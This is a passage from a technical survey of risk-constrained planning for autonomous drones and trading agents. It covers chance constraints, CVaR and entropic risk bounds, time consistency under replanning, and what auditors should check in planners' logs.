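Vehicle planners often work without the table. They plan a path under a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe region. Wang and Gros distinguish limits on single steps from limits on the whole mission. The two can be far apart. With the constant hazard, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step came to 9.5% over 1,000 steps.

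Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, start with the mission cap and plan to meet it. Their planner accepts a separate probability limit for each type of failure. In one example, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The probability that it fails to reach these places on time must be below 1%, and the probability that it enters a storm or a no-fly zone must be at most 0.0001%.

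The planner relies on Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If δᵢ is the risk allowed at step i, the mission cap holds whenever

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

The planner can choose the shares of the risk. Ono and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a racing car whose probability of hitting a wall must be at most 0.1%. A narrow safety margin saves time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good plan takes most of its risk at the corner.

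If position errors are normally distributed, each step's share of the risk determines how far the car must stay from the wall. With ten steps and a standard deviation of one metre, equal shares of 0.01% require a margin of 3.72 metres at every step. If the corner gets 0.09% and the other nine steps split the remaining 0.01% equally, the margin shrinks to 3.12 metres at the corner and grows to 4.24 metres elsewhere. The total allowed risk is still 0.1%, but the car can take a shorter path.

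The guarantee is stricter than necessary because the sum counts a mission with two violations twice. This usually matters little for small budgets. If violations at different steps are independent, a plan that uses its full 1% budget has a true failure probability above 0.99%. But if all N constraints fail together or not at all, the true probability is only Δ/N. The fishery comes close to this case, since a collapsed stock rarely recovers and each failure counts again at every later step. Schmid and colleagues found that Boole's inequality made the fishery's 75% target look unattainable.

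The method is fast because it turns the problem into a convex optimisation, which standard software solves reliably. Ono and colleagues get this form by assuming linear motion and normally distributed disturbances. If there are obstacles, the method must also search over ways around them. Heavy-tailed gusts or a damaged rotor may break these assumptions, in which case the certificate applies only to the simplified model of the drone.

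### Failure as a total that grows too large

Some failures have no single moment. A battery-powered drone may fail its mission because it uses more than 100 units of energy in all, and no individual manoeuvre is to blame. The probability of running out depends on how much it has used already, so the recursion needs an augmented state with the cost so far, y:

p(t, s, y) = E[ p(t+1, s′, y + c) ]

where c is the cost of the step. At the end, p is 1 if y has reached the threshold x and 0 otherwise.

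This is still a plain average, but it needs a larger table because the computer has to divide y into levels. If the computer rounds every cost up and the drone keeps the same rounded record in flight, the true failure probability cannot exceed the computed one, so an auditor can safely use the result. The rounding errors add up, though, so keeping the total error within one unit over 100 steps requires levels 0.01 units apart. That means 10,000 levels for each ordinary state, so a model with 10,000 states grows to 100 million.

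### CVaR of the total cost

Designers may also want to limit how bad the worst missions are, and CVaR of the total cost does this. The minimisation formula from the opening section comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, and it suggests a way to train the agent. Write z for the cutoff, since t now counts steps. Then

min over π of CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + (1/α) × min over π of E[max(X − z, 0)] }

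For a fixed cutoff z, the inner problem is to minimise the average amount by which the mission's cost exceeds z. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to solve it, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. The agent adds the cost so far, y, to its state, and an ordinary recursion minimises the average of max(y − z, 0) at the end of the mission. The designer then searches over z, a single number.

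The resulting policy can choose different actions in the same ordinary state, depending on how much cost has built up. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and the last decision is between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 10 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. If the drone has already spent 4, the sure cost keeps the total below the cutoff, while the gamble has an average excess of 0.8, so the drone takes the sure cost. If it has already spent 12, the sure cost leads to an excess of 5 and the gamble to an average excess of 4, so it gambles. Above the cutoff, the agent minimises its average cost. This is correct for CVaR, but an operator may be surprised that the drone takes more risk once its costs are high.

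CVaR also gives a guarantee about failure. Suppose failure means a total cost of at least x. If the failure probability were α or more, the worst share α of missions would consist entirely of failures, and their average cost would be at least x. Therefore

if CVaR_α(X) < x, then P(X ≥ x) < α

The guarantee only bounds the failure rate by α. If an agent trained at α = 5% reaches a CVaR below the failure threshold, then fewer than 5% of missions fail. This doesn't show that the agent meets a limit of 10⁻⁷, which is half a million times lower.

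For example, two battery policies can have the same CVaR at 5% but different failure rates. Under the first, the worst 5% of missions all use 75 units, so CVaR is 75 and the drone never reaches its limit of 100. Under the second, one mission in 10,000 uses 125 units, and the rest of the worst 5% use about 74.9. CVaR is again 75, but the drone fails a thousand times more often than a target of 10⁻⁷ per mission allows.

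If costs cannot be negative, there is a sharper bound. All the failures lie in the worst share α and each costs at least x, so once CVaR is below x,

P(X ≥ x) ≤ α × CVaR_α(X) / x

For the battery, this tightens the upper bound from 5% to 3.75%. Proving a bound of 10⁻⁷ from the 5% tail would require a CVaR of at most 0.0002 units, which is impossible because the drone uses more energy than that to fly.

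Designers can instead set α to 10⁻⁷. The exact recursion still works well, because α does not affect the inner problem and enters only in the search for z. But the result then depends on how the model represents one mission in ten million. An agent that learns from simulation would encounter, on average, one relevant mission in every ten million it flies.

For a failure indicator, minimising CVaR has no advantage over minimising p, because CVaR equals p/α until it reaches its maximum of 1. Once p exceeds α, CVaR stays at 1, so with α = 5% the agent has no reason to prefer a failure rate of 6% to one of 60%. The extra state CVaR needs is worthwhile when the size of the harm matters as well as its frequency.

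### New algorithms and how many samples they need

Bäuerle and Ott's method penalizes the agent only at the end of the mission. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, because the agent gets no signal about which of its hundred decisions caused the damage. The method also has a mathematical problem when missions have no fixed end. Muni and colleagues show that, among bounded value functions, its recursion converges to the function that is zero everywhere, which contains no information. It gives the right answer only if the computation starts inside a narrow class of unbounded functions, which is hard to ensure with a neural network.

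Their solution is to charge each step for the excess that it adds:

max(y + c − z, 0) − max(y − z, 0)

If the cutoff is 10 and the agent has already accumulated a cost of 8, a step that costs 5 incurs a charge of 3, and a later step that costs 2 incurs a charge of 2. The charges add up to 5, the amount by which the final total of 15 exceeds the cutoff. The best policy is therefore the same, but the agent gets its feedback when the cost arises. Muni and colleagues prove that the new recursion has the correct value as its only bounded solution.

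The method then divides the running record into discrete levels and uses recursions to compute the upper and lower bounds on the true value that an auditor needs. A single computation covers every risk level because only the difference between the cutoff and the cost so far matters, and each risk level starts from a different value of that difference.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same step-by-step charges to work out how much data such methods need. They assume that a designer can draw random next states from any state and action. For a broad class of total-outcome risk measures, the number of draws that suffices to find a nearly optimal policy grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

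S × A × T⁴ × L² / ε²

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error, and L is the steepest slope of the function that the risk measure applies to the total cost. Checking the risk of a given policy takes fewer draws by a factor of T if the policy's behaviour does not change abruptly with the cost so far.

S counts only the ordinary states. The running record enlarges the table but not the amount of data needed, because the agent can compute the record from costs it already knows. For CVaR, the slope L is 1/α, so moving from α = 5% to 10⁻⁷ multiplies this general bound by 250 billion. The bound may overstate how much data CVaR requires, but any method that learns from plain samples will still have too few missions in so small a tail.

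Muni and colleagues also warn about the popular shortcut of picking the action with the best predicted CVaR at each step, using distributional reinforcement learning, which trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns. Earlier work by Lim and Malik found that such methods optimise neither the CVaR of the total return nor the nested CVaR.

### A rival method that can overstate safety

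A running cost can take any value in a wide range, so many researchers have tried to replace it with a risk level between 0 and 1. They use the definition of CVaR as the worst average over reweighted outcomes. The level starts at α. At each step, an imagined opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by some factor, and the level carried into that state is the old level times that factor. The agent chooses its action based on the ordinary state and the current level.

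Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm on this basis in 2015, and many others built on it. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found small example problems where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). They work with returns, so a higher CVaR is better. They prove that the recursion's value is never below the policy's true CVaR and can be above it, so the method can make a policy look safer than it is.

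The error arises because the recursion lets the policy's actions change with the reweighting. A harsher reweighting changes the risk level, so the policy switches to the action meant for that level. In a real mission, the rule that links each history to an action is already fixed, and CVaR is the average under the worst permitted reweighting for that rule. The recursion computes the average under one permitted reweighting, which need not be the worst. The decomposition remains valid for a policy whose actions depend only on the actual history.

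Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, whatever the algorithm. They advise designers to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. An auditor who receives a CVaR score from this family of methods should ask for it to be recomputed from the policy's total costs, since the error favours the designer.

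### Entropic risk and the Chernoff bound

The entropic measure needs no running record, provided that the designers do not discount. Write β for the degree of caution, because γ now stands for the discount factor:

ρ_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

Consider a mission with two steps that cost c₁ and c₂. The nested objective first replaces the second cost with ρ₂, its entropic risk given what happened at the first step. By definition, exp(βρ₂) is the average of exp(βc₂) given the first step. The nested score is therefore

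(1/β) log E[exp(βc₁) × exp(βρ₂)] = (1/β) log E[exp(β(c₁ + c₂))]

which is the entropic risk of the total. The exponential turns a sum into a product, and averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. The argument extends to any number of steps, so designers get the easy recursion of a nested objective and the meaning of a total-outcome one.

It also leads to a bound on the failure probability. A mission with a total cost of at least x contributes at least exp(βx) to the average of exp(βX), so

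P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−β(x − ρ))

This is the Chernoff bound. With β = 2, an entropic risk of ρ = 3 and a failure threshold of x = 12, the probability of failure is at most exp(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. An agent with that entropic risk therefore meets a target of 10⁻⁷. Training on CVaR at 5% could not establish that the agent meets this target.

The certificate depends on how accurately the model represents rare, high costs. Suppose the model omits a one-in-a-million event that raises the total cost to 12. Including it would raise ρ from 3 to 5.1 and the bound to about 10⁻⁶, so the drone would no longer meet the target. Even with the event in the model, a simulation of 100,000 missions has a 90% chance of never sampling it, and the estimated ρ would then stay at 3. If the cost distribution has a heavy tail, such as one that falls off like a power of the cost, the average of exp(βX) is infinite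 and there is no bound.

The choice of β also affects the bound. A normally distributed total cost with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has an entropic risk of 3 at β = 2. At β = 10, its entropic risk is 7 and the bound falls from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 2 × 10⁻²². The smaller bound isn't credible for a real drone, but the larger one could easily have been slightly too high to meet the safety target.

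Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, turn this into a planning method. They compute the best policy for every β and choose the policy and β that give the lowest bound. This is feasible because the same policy stays best over whole intervals of β, leaving a finite number of policies to find. They prove how far β can move before the best policy might change, so the algorithm can skip the values in between. When the policy does change, it usually changes in only one state at one step.

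The policy with the lowest bound may not have the lowest failure probability. Designers can compute the actual threshold probability of each policy on the list and choose the policy with the lowest. All of these policies depend only on the ordinary state and the step, so a policy that also uses the cost accumulated so far might still do better.

The same calculation supports a CVaR guarantee, because adding log(1/α)/β to ρ gives an upper bound on CVaR at level α. With β = 2, ρ = 3 and α = 10⁻⁷, the bound is 11.06, so CVaR is below the threshold of 12. Marthe and colleagues note that such bounds are tighter when the distribution has light tails, and that their method is most useful when costs take many different values, because keeping a running record then takes a lot of computation.

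### What discounting does to entropic risk

Discounting separates the nested and total versions again. Multiplying a cost by γ changes the degree of caution that applies to it:

ρ_β(γX) = γ × ρ_βγ(X)

To optimise the entropic risk of the discounted total, the recursion must use a risk-aversion coefficient of βγᵗ at step t. With β = 2 and γ = 0.99, this coefficient falls to 0.27 by step 200, whereas the usual nested recursion keeps it at 2.

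*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) studies the nested version, whose advantage is that one rule for choosing actions is optimal at every step. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap between the two versions shrinks at least in proportion to β as β approaches zero. This result is little help with strict targets, because a Chernoff bound of 10⁻⁷ requires β(x − ρ) to be at least 16.1, which rules out a very small β.

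When the scores are costs, the gap is in the safe direction. Entropic risk rises with β, and the nested version never uses a lower β than the total version, so its score is at least as high. An auditor can therefore put the nested score into the Chernoff bound and still get a valid upper limit. But that limit applies to the discounted total, and a drone can exceed its battery's real capacity while its discounted energy use stays below the threshold.

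Learned scores need more caution. To train on large problems, Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithm of an average with a lower bound that is easier to estimate. For a risk-averse agent, this makes the score too favourable. The method may still train a good policy, but its learned score can't be used to certify that the policy meets the safety target.

### Operation without end and targets per hour

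A drone that patrols for years has no natural mission length. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability that it stays safe forever is zero. Every policy therefore has a failure probability of 1, and the useful quantity is a long-run failure rate. Defining this rate requires a model in which a new drone replaces each one that crashes, because otherwise the crashed state would eventually dominate every average.

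A limit on failures per hour can still take the form of a linear constraint. If r is the permitted rate, E[F]/E[T] ≤ r means

E[F] − r × E[T] ≤ 0

The penalty method subtracts a penalty w from the agent's reward for each crash and adds w × r for each hour of flight, where r is the hourly crash limit. With a penalty of 10 million and a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the agent gains 10 units of reward per flight hour, which may be enough to make the empty circling described earlier worthwhile. A second limit, set per delivery, removes the benefit of those hours.

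Long-run CVaR applies when every step has a cost and the regulator cares about the worst steps. It is the average cost over the worst share α of all steps in the long run, and the same formula as before computes it:

long-run CVaR = min over z of { z + (1/α) × long-run average of max(c − z, 0) }

The cutoff now applies to the cost of a single step instead of a running total. For each z, the designer solves an ordinary long-run average problem, and the agent needs no record of past costs. If the steps are one minute long and c measures how far the drone strays into a power line's safety zone, a long-run CVaR at 1% of less than 2 metres guarantees that the drone strays 2 metres or more into the zone in fewer than 1% of minutes.

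Long-run CVaR ignores the order of events. A hundred consecutive bad minutes affect it as much as a hundred spread over a year, though the consecutive ones may destroy the drone. For a crash indicator, it is again the crash rate divided by α, so it has no advantage over the rate itself.

Another option is to limit the risk over a finite interval. A bound over one hour is closer to what most operators mean by an hourly target than an average over an infinite horizon is. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) describes a planner that keeps risk within an upper bound over a given episode or period. In two sets of simulations, it was both safer and less cautious than several existing planners, and the team also demonstrated it on a full-sized autonomous lorry.

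The methods differ in what they prove and in how much they cost to solve. Every guarantee below assumes that the model is accurate.

| Objective | Guarantee | Extra state | Cost of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability | The exact mission failure probability | None if failure ends the mission, otherwise one yes/no record | One ordinary recursion |
| Most reward with failure probability at most Δ | Mission failure probability at most Δ, averaged over any coin toss | As above | One linear program, or a recursion for each penalty tried |
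| Path with a risk budget split among steps | Mission failure probability at most Δ, often with some to spare | None | Fast convex optimisation for linear motion and normal errors, with an extra search around obstacles |
| Lowest probability that total cost reaches x | That probability, up to rounding | Cost so far | One recursion on a much larger table |
| CVaR of total cost at level α | Failure probability below α if CVaR is below x | Cost so far, or budget left | One recursion on a much larger table and a search over the cutoff |
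| Entropic risk of total cost, undiscounted | Failure probability at most exp(−β(x − ρ)) | None | One ordinary recursion for each β |
| Long-run failure rate | Average failures per hour | None if each failure leads to a restart | A long-run average problem for each penalty tried |
| Long-run CVaR at level α | Share of steps with a cost of at least x is below α if CVaR is below x | None | A long-run average problem for each cutoff |

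## Keeping the mission guarantee when the agent replans

A guarantee on the mission failure probability holds only if the drone follows the policy the designers computed it for. Many agents plan at take-off and then replan during the flight with newer information. The new plan can break the guarantee even if it meets the same cap as the old one.

Suppose a 10-hour mission has a cap of 1% and the drone recomputes its plan every hour. Each time, the planner looks for the most rewarding plan with at most a 1% chance of failure in the rest of the mission. If the best reward comes from taking all of that risk in the next hour, the drone does so, and an hour later it gets a fresh 1%. Its mission failure probability is

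1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Every plan met the 1% cap, but the risk over the whole mission is almost ten times the cap. A drone that replanned every minute and used the full 1% each time would fail on 99.8% of missions. A planner that spreads each new 1% evenly over the remaining hours does better, but its risk still rises from 0.1% in the first hour to 0.11% in the second and 1% in the last, for a mission total of 2.9%.

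This mistake can occur less obviously in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Wang and Gros point out that some of these controllers enforce their limit only over the period they plan for, which is typically shorter than the mission. In 2022 they knew of no such controller with a rigorous guarantee for the whole mission.

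With a target of 1% per hour, the risk budget renews every hour by design, and with a target per mission, it renews at each take-off. But it is a mistake to renew a mission's budget in the middle of the mission.

### Carrying the budget forward

The simplest remedy is to subtract the risk already used from the mission's 1% cap. If the first hour of the plan uses 0.4%, the drone enters the second hour with 0.6% left, and the planner must stay within that. The shares then add up to at most 1%, so the mission meets its cap by Boole's inequality. The remaining budget becomes part of the augmented state, and the drone logs it every time it replans.

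Subtraction is too strict when the risk depends on the conditions the drone meets. On the earlier detour, 10% of missions meet strong wind and 10% of those fail, which makes 1% overall. Once the wind is strong, there may be no way to get the risk below 10%. In that case, a planner limited to 1% risk will find no plan.

Control engineers call a planner recursively feasible if it can always find an acceptable plan at the next step. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, get a form of this property by carrying forward the remaining probability of safety, which stays constant on average. When the drone arrives in a new state, its budget becomes the old plan's failure probability from that state, which the recursion for a fixed policy has already supplied. The drone may switch to any plan that fails with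 at most this probability, and the old plan always qualifies, so the planner always has an acceptable plan. Switching cannot raise the average failure probability, so the mission failure probability never rises above its value at take-off.

On the detour, the drone takes off with a risk budget of 1%, which becomes 10% in strong wind or 0% in calm air. The average, weighted by the probability of each wind condition, is still 1%. If the planner kept the 10% in strong wind but reset the budget to 1% in calm air, the mission failure probability could reach 1.9%.

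If designers found the policy by applying a penalty w to each failure, the drone can also store w and replan with it. The objective is then a plain average, so replanning gives the same plan or one with an equal score. Plans with equal scores can still have different failure probabilities, which is a reason to keep the budget as well. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, treat CVaR in a similar way. They fix the cutoff found at the start, which again leaves an average as the objective.

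### An investor who recalculates

Rudloff and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by replanning. Their investor again divides money between cash and the asset that doubles or halves, but now applies the earlier mix of the average outcome and the worst 5% of outcomes only once, to final wealth.

With one unit of money and two periods, the best plan puts half in the risky asset at the start. If the asset halves, the investor has 0.75 and moves everything into cash. If it doubles, the investor has 1.5 and puts everything into the risky asset, ending with either 3 or 0.75. This gamble is acceptable because its bad result, 0.75, is no worse than the result of a bad first period.

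When an investor recalculates after a good first period, the gamble between 3 and 0.75 scores half of 1.875 plus half of 0.75, or 1.31, while cash scores 1.5. The investor therefore puts nothing into the risky asset, although the plan was to put everything into it.

| Investor | Final wealth in the four equally likely cases | Average | Worst 5% | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.3125 | 0.75 | 1.031 |
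| Recalculates | 1.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Holds cash throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The gap between the planned and the achieved score is 9.09% of the planned score. The investor who recalculates does worse than one who never invests, because the first purchase made sense only if a second followed, and the investor never made the second. An investor with the nested version of the same objective holds cash throughout and scores 1.

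The gap depends heavily on the length of the plan and the weight given to the worst cases. It is zero if the investor cares only about the average. It is also zero if the investor cares only about the worst 5%, because that investor holds cash under either method. With a weight of 80% on the worst cases, the gap rises from zero for a two-period plan to 67.58% for a ten-period plan. With a weight of 90%, it is zero for plans of up to five periods and 63% for ten. Designers who test a replanning agent only on short missions could therefore miss the problem.

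Rudloff and colleagues conclude that investors should use the nested objective. Their argument is strong for an investor who is bound to recalculate, but weaker for a drone that can keep to its plan, because the investor's original plan scores higher than cash by the measure the investor chose at the start.

### The case against precommitment

In the formulation in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026), the decision maker commits to rules for responding to whatever happens, so a precommitted drone still turns back in strong wind if its policy requires it.

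Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, report the usual arguments for total-outcome objectives. These objectives are easier to specify than nested ones and closer to how people judge whether a final result is acceptable. A nested objective requires a one-step risk measure for every period and state, which most people would struggle to specify.

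The most serious safety objection to a precommitted plan is that it can accept a high risk in states that were unlikely at the start. The detour's 1% risk is an average, and people beneath the drone in strong wind are exposed to a 10% risk.

Rudloff and colleagues object that a precommitted agent can look indifferent to risk. After a good first period, their investor bets everything on the asset with the higher average return, as a risk-neutral investor would. The worst cases all leave wealth at 0.75, and the bet cannot push it lower.

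Shapiro and Pichler raise a more abstract objection, based on a principle from Shapiro's earlier work that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. The CVaR cutoff breaks this principle because the planner fixes it before seeing any data, and a mission budget breaks it too. Suppose a drone's plan reserves its whole 1% risk budget for strong wind, and the air turns out to be calm. The drone still has to refuse a shortcut with a 0.5% risk, which looks irrational to a supervisor who watches only this flight.

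From an auditor's point of view, the target requires it, because calm and windy missions share one failure budget. If every calm mission took the shortcut, the overall failure probability would rise to 1.45%. The principle makes sense for a decision maker who cares only about the rest of this flight, but a regulator who caps failures over all flights has a reason to reject it.

### Adding conditional limits to the mission target

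The objection about unlikely states remains, but a regulator can answer it by setting a second limit. Suppose the rules allow a failure probability of 2% per mission and 5% once the drone is in strong wind, and the drone can reduce its failure probability in strong wind from 10% to 4.5% by turning back when the wind picks up.

| Policy | Mission failure probability | Failure probability in strong wind | Nested CVaR at 5% |
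|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 4% | Does not arise | 0.8 |
| Detour, carry on in strong wind | 1% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Detour, turn back in strong wind | 0.45% | 4.5% | 0.9 |

Only the last policy meets both limits. An agent that minimises nested CVaR chooses the direct route, which has twice the permitted mission risk and nearly nine times the risk of the detour with the option to turn back. The nested objective makes the agent cautious in strong wind, but nobody chose how cautious, and an auditor cannot infer a limit of 5% in strong wind from a score of 0.9.

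Both limits also apply when the agent replans. In strong wind, the drone's risk budget is the lower of the conditional limit and the failure probability its plan already had at that point. Replanning within that budget cannot raise the mission's failure probability. Aviation's rules on hidden failures likewise limit both the total risk and the risk that remains after a failure.

Nested objectives do have an advantage here, because they make the agent cautious in every state of the model, including those that no regulator thought to name. A regulator could try to match this by limiting the remaining risk in every state, but the drone couldn't meet that limit in states where it has no safe option, such as a battery fire. The rules would have to exempt those states and cap the probability of reaching them.

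This caution can also be counterproductive. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tests a planner that can gather information before it acts and can use nested risk instead of a plain average. Nested risk made the worst outcomes less severe only at the stricter of its risk levels, and it lowered average performance there. With a low weight on risk, it could make the worst outcomes more severe. Useful information separates good cases from bad ones, and the nested objective penalises that spread. A mildly cautious planner therefore gathered less information and took the bold action without protection. A drone with such an objective might skip a weather check because the forecast could be bad.

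### Weaker forms of consistency

The conflict arises partly because time consistency is a strict requirement. *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures* (Roorda and Schumacher, 2012) studies weaker versions. The main one, sequential consistency, requires a position to be acceptable now if it is sure to be acceptable at some later date, and unacceptable now if it is sure to be unacceptable later. Equivalently, today's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores that could follow.

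The earlier gamble on two moves fails this test because it scored 48 at the start and 60 after either first move. The mission failure probability always passes because it is the average of the later conditional probabilities. CVaR of the failure indicator also passes because it depends only on the failure probability and never falls when that probability rises.

A plan can exceed a limit on the CVaR of its cost when judged beforehand, yet meet that limit in every situation that could arise later. At a level of 50%, CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of cases. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the cost is 10 with a probability of 25% and otherwise 0, so the CVaR is 5. In the other, the cost is 5 for certain, so the CVaR is also 5. Judged before the situation is known, however, the CVaR is 6.25. A supervisor with a limit of 5 would therefore reject the plan beforehand,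 even though they would be sure to accept it once they knew the situation.

Roorda and Schumacher think the weaker versions suit a score that sets a reserve better than one that sets a price, because a reserve only has to be large enough. A safety cap is like a reserve in this respect. They also prove that, in markets with prices set by coherent measures, the "acceptable" half of sequential consistency is enough to rule out riskless profits, under a mild technical condition. This weakens the argument, sometimes made for full consistency, that others can exploit an agent whose preferences reverse.

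Under mild conditions, the risk measure chosen at the start has at most one consistent update, and sometimes none. This holds even for conditional consistency, the weakest version in the paper. Under conditional consistency, a position is acceptable later only if it would be acceptable now, both as a whole and when restricted to any event known by then. For coherent measures, the update keeps the original set of probability models and adjusts each to what has happened. In the two-move gamble, this gives the scores of 60. Consistency therefore can't justify bringing in a stricter measure halfway through a mission, though a designer may have other good reasons to do so.

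Roorda and Schumacher expect a nested quantile, a "VaR of VaR's", to be very conservative. To keep caution from accumulating, they propose a total budget for the entropic measure's degree of caution, divided among the steps. The score is the most pessimistic one that any permitted division gives. This limits the total caution however many steps the mission has, but the score is still not a failure probability.

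### Risk levels that change during the mission

A total-outcome plan can also stay consistent if the risk level changes along the way. Godin showed in 2016 that, under technical conditions, a plan that minimises the CVaR of the total cost stays optimal under a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time, according to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026).

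Shapiro and Pichler give a formula for the level. With α as the share of worst outcomes, the level in state s is

α(s) = α × ζ(s)

where ζ(s) is the factor by which the worst permitted reweighting multiplies the probability of reaching s. If no costs are tied at the cutoff, α(s) is the share of missions through s that end up among the worst α of all missions. Suppose the costliest 5% of missions all come from the 10% that meet strong wind. Half the windy missions are then in the tail, so the level is 50% in strong wind and 0%, the worst case, in calm air. The average is 5%. A drone that recalculated in strong wind with the original 5% would be much stricter than its own plan.

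Shapiro and Pichler describe the adjustment as accepting more risk after good news and less after bad. That fits the investor above, but for CVaR alone their formula implies the reverse. After bad news the CVaR level rises towards 100%, where CVaR equals the plain average. The battery-powered drone also took more risk after bad news, when it gambled after its costs had passed the cutoff.

The formula is more useful for explaining a plan than for finding one, because the levels depend on the costs of the optimal plan. Zhang and Godin consider the sequence of levels hard to derive and do not compute it. Godbout and Durand show how a search based on a similar decomposition can go wrong.

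The discounted entropic measure is an easier case. Its degree of caution follows a fixed schedule, so an agent needs only the time since take-off to replan correctly. If the agent restarts the clock or keeps its caution constant, it optimises a different objective. Jonnalagadda and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the resulting difference in scores, and the bound grows with mission length.

### Nested measures built around a policy

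In November 2026, Shapiro and Li showed that designers can construct a nested objective that makes almost any given policy time consistent. The condition is that, in every state, each alternative has a positive probability of costing at least as much as the policy's choice. The constructed measure includes only the cases where the alternative costs at least as much, and scores it by its extra cost in those cases. The given policy scores 0 in every state and no other policy scores less, so recalculating later gives the agent no reason to abandon it.

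For example, suppose a gust occurs on half of all crossings. Policy A has a loss of 1 without a gust and 1,000 when a gust crashes the drone. Policy B takes a safe route and always has a loss of 5. B's loss is higher than A's when there is no gust, so A meets the condition. With CVaR at 5% as the underlying measure, A scores 0 and B scores 4. A is therefore optimal and time consistent, even though it crashes the drone on half its missions.

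Shapiro and Li note that the measures depend on the given policy and on more than the distribution of its costs, and they do not present the construction as a safety test. Shapiro and Pichler had already remarked that adjusting the preferences can make any problem time consistent. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from a claim that a policy is time consistent under some nested objective. The designers need to say which objective it is and whether they chose it before they had the policy.

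### Two hedging agents compared

Zhang and Godin trained both kinds of agent on the same financial task. The agent sells a one-year option on a basket of four US bank shares for about $12, then trades the shares every day to offset what it may owe at the end. One agent minimised CVaR of the total loss at 5%. The other minimised nested CVaR at the same level, applied afresh each day. Zhang and Godin trained six versions of the nested agent, which differ in the formula used to estimate risk. They tested all the agents on sets of 10,000 simulated price histories and repeated the test with less time left until the option expires. The figures below are the average loss, in dollars, over the worst 5% of cases:

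| Time to expiry | Total-outcome agent | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 8 months | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 months | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

Over the full year, the total-outcome agent had the smaller tail loss and made an average profit of $0.22, while the nested agents lost about $1.10. With six months or less to go, the nested agents had the smaller tail losses. Zhang and Godin explain that the total-outcome agent holds more shares because shares tend to rise, and the expected gain reduces losses at the end of the year. Holding more shares also makes its results more variable during the year, and over two months the expected gain has little time to build up.

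This is good evidence that each objective does best by its own measure. An auditor with a one-year target should prefer the first agent, while a supervisor who wants to limit risk over the next two months at every point has reason to prefer the second. The comparison doesn't include a total-outcome agent with an explicit limit on short-term risk, which might have done well on both measures.

The experiment may also understate what precommitment can achieve, because neither agent's state includes its cash account. This omission doesn't affect the nested objective, but the best policy for CVaR of the total loss generally depends on gains and losses so far. The short tests also start from fresh initial conditions, so they don't measure the risk in situations an agent reaches after ten months of its own trading.

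The nested score was of little use for forecasting losses. For one nested agent it was 137, more than eight times the total-outcome agent's CVaR on the same scale. A slower nested simulation gave 150 for the same policy. For another version, the learned score was 108 and the simulated one 154, so the learned score was almost a third too low.

### What to inspect

An auditor should first find out whether the agent replans. A planner that runs in flight does, as does a policy that keeps learning after release, but a stored table that gives an action for each situation does not. Backup controllers are easy to overlook, because they may take over only in an emergency and start with their own budget.

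If the agent replans, the auditor needs to know what the agent carries forward. Depending on the objective, this could be the remaining failure budget, the penalty or cutoff fixed at the start, the cost so far, or the time since take-off. Each time the agent replans, the log should record the budget, the failure probabilities of the old and new plans from the current state, and the version of the model that produced them. The auditor can then check that no new plan's failure probability exceeded its budget.

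Averaging the logged budgets across missions provides another check. If failed missions count as 100%, the average at any given hour should be no higher than the budget at take-off (1% for the detour), apart from chance variation. A clearly higher average suggests that something has reset the budget, or that strong wind is more common than the model assumes.

A software restart could accidentally reset the risk budget if the drone keeps its record of the budget only in temporary memory. The record should therefore survive a restart, and a drone that has lost it should switch to its safest available plan. An operator could also reset the budget deliberately by dividing a 10-hour survey into ten one-hour missions, each with a 1% cap on the probability of failure. The probability that at least one mission fails could then reach 9.6%, even though each one complies with the rule. The regulator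 can prevent this by defining when a mission ends.

New forecasts are harder to deal with. Suppose the drone's remaining risk allowance is 0.9% when an updated weather model puts the failure probability of its current plan at 3%. The original calculation was wrong, even though the drone kept within its allowance. The drone should look for a plan within 0.9%. If there is none, it should take the safest plan available and log a breach. Only a named person outside the planner should have the authority to approve a higher figure.

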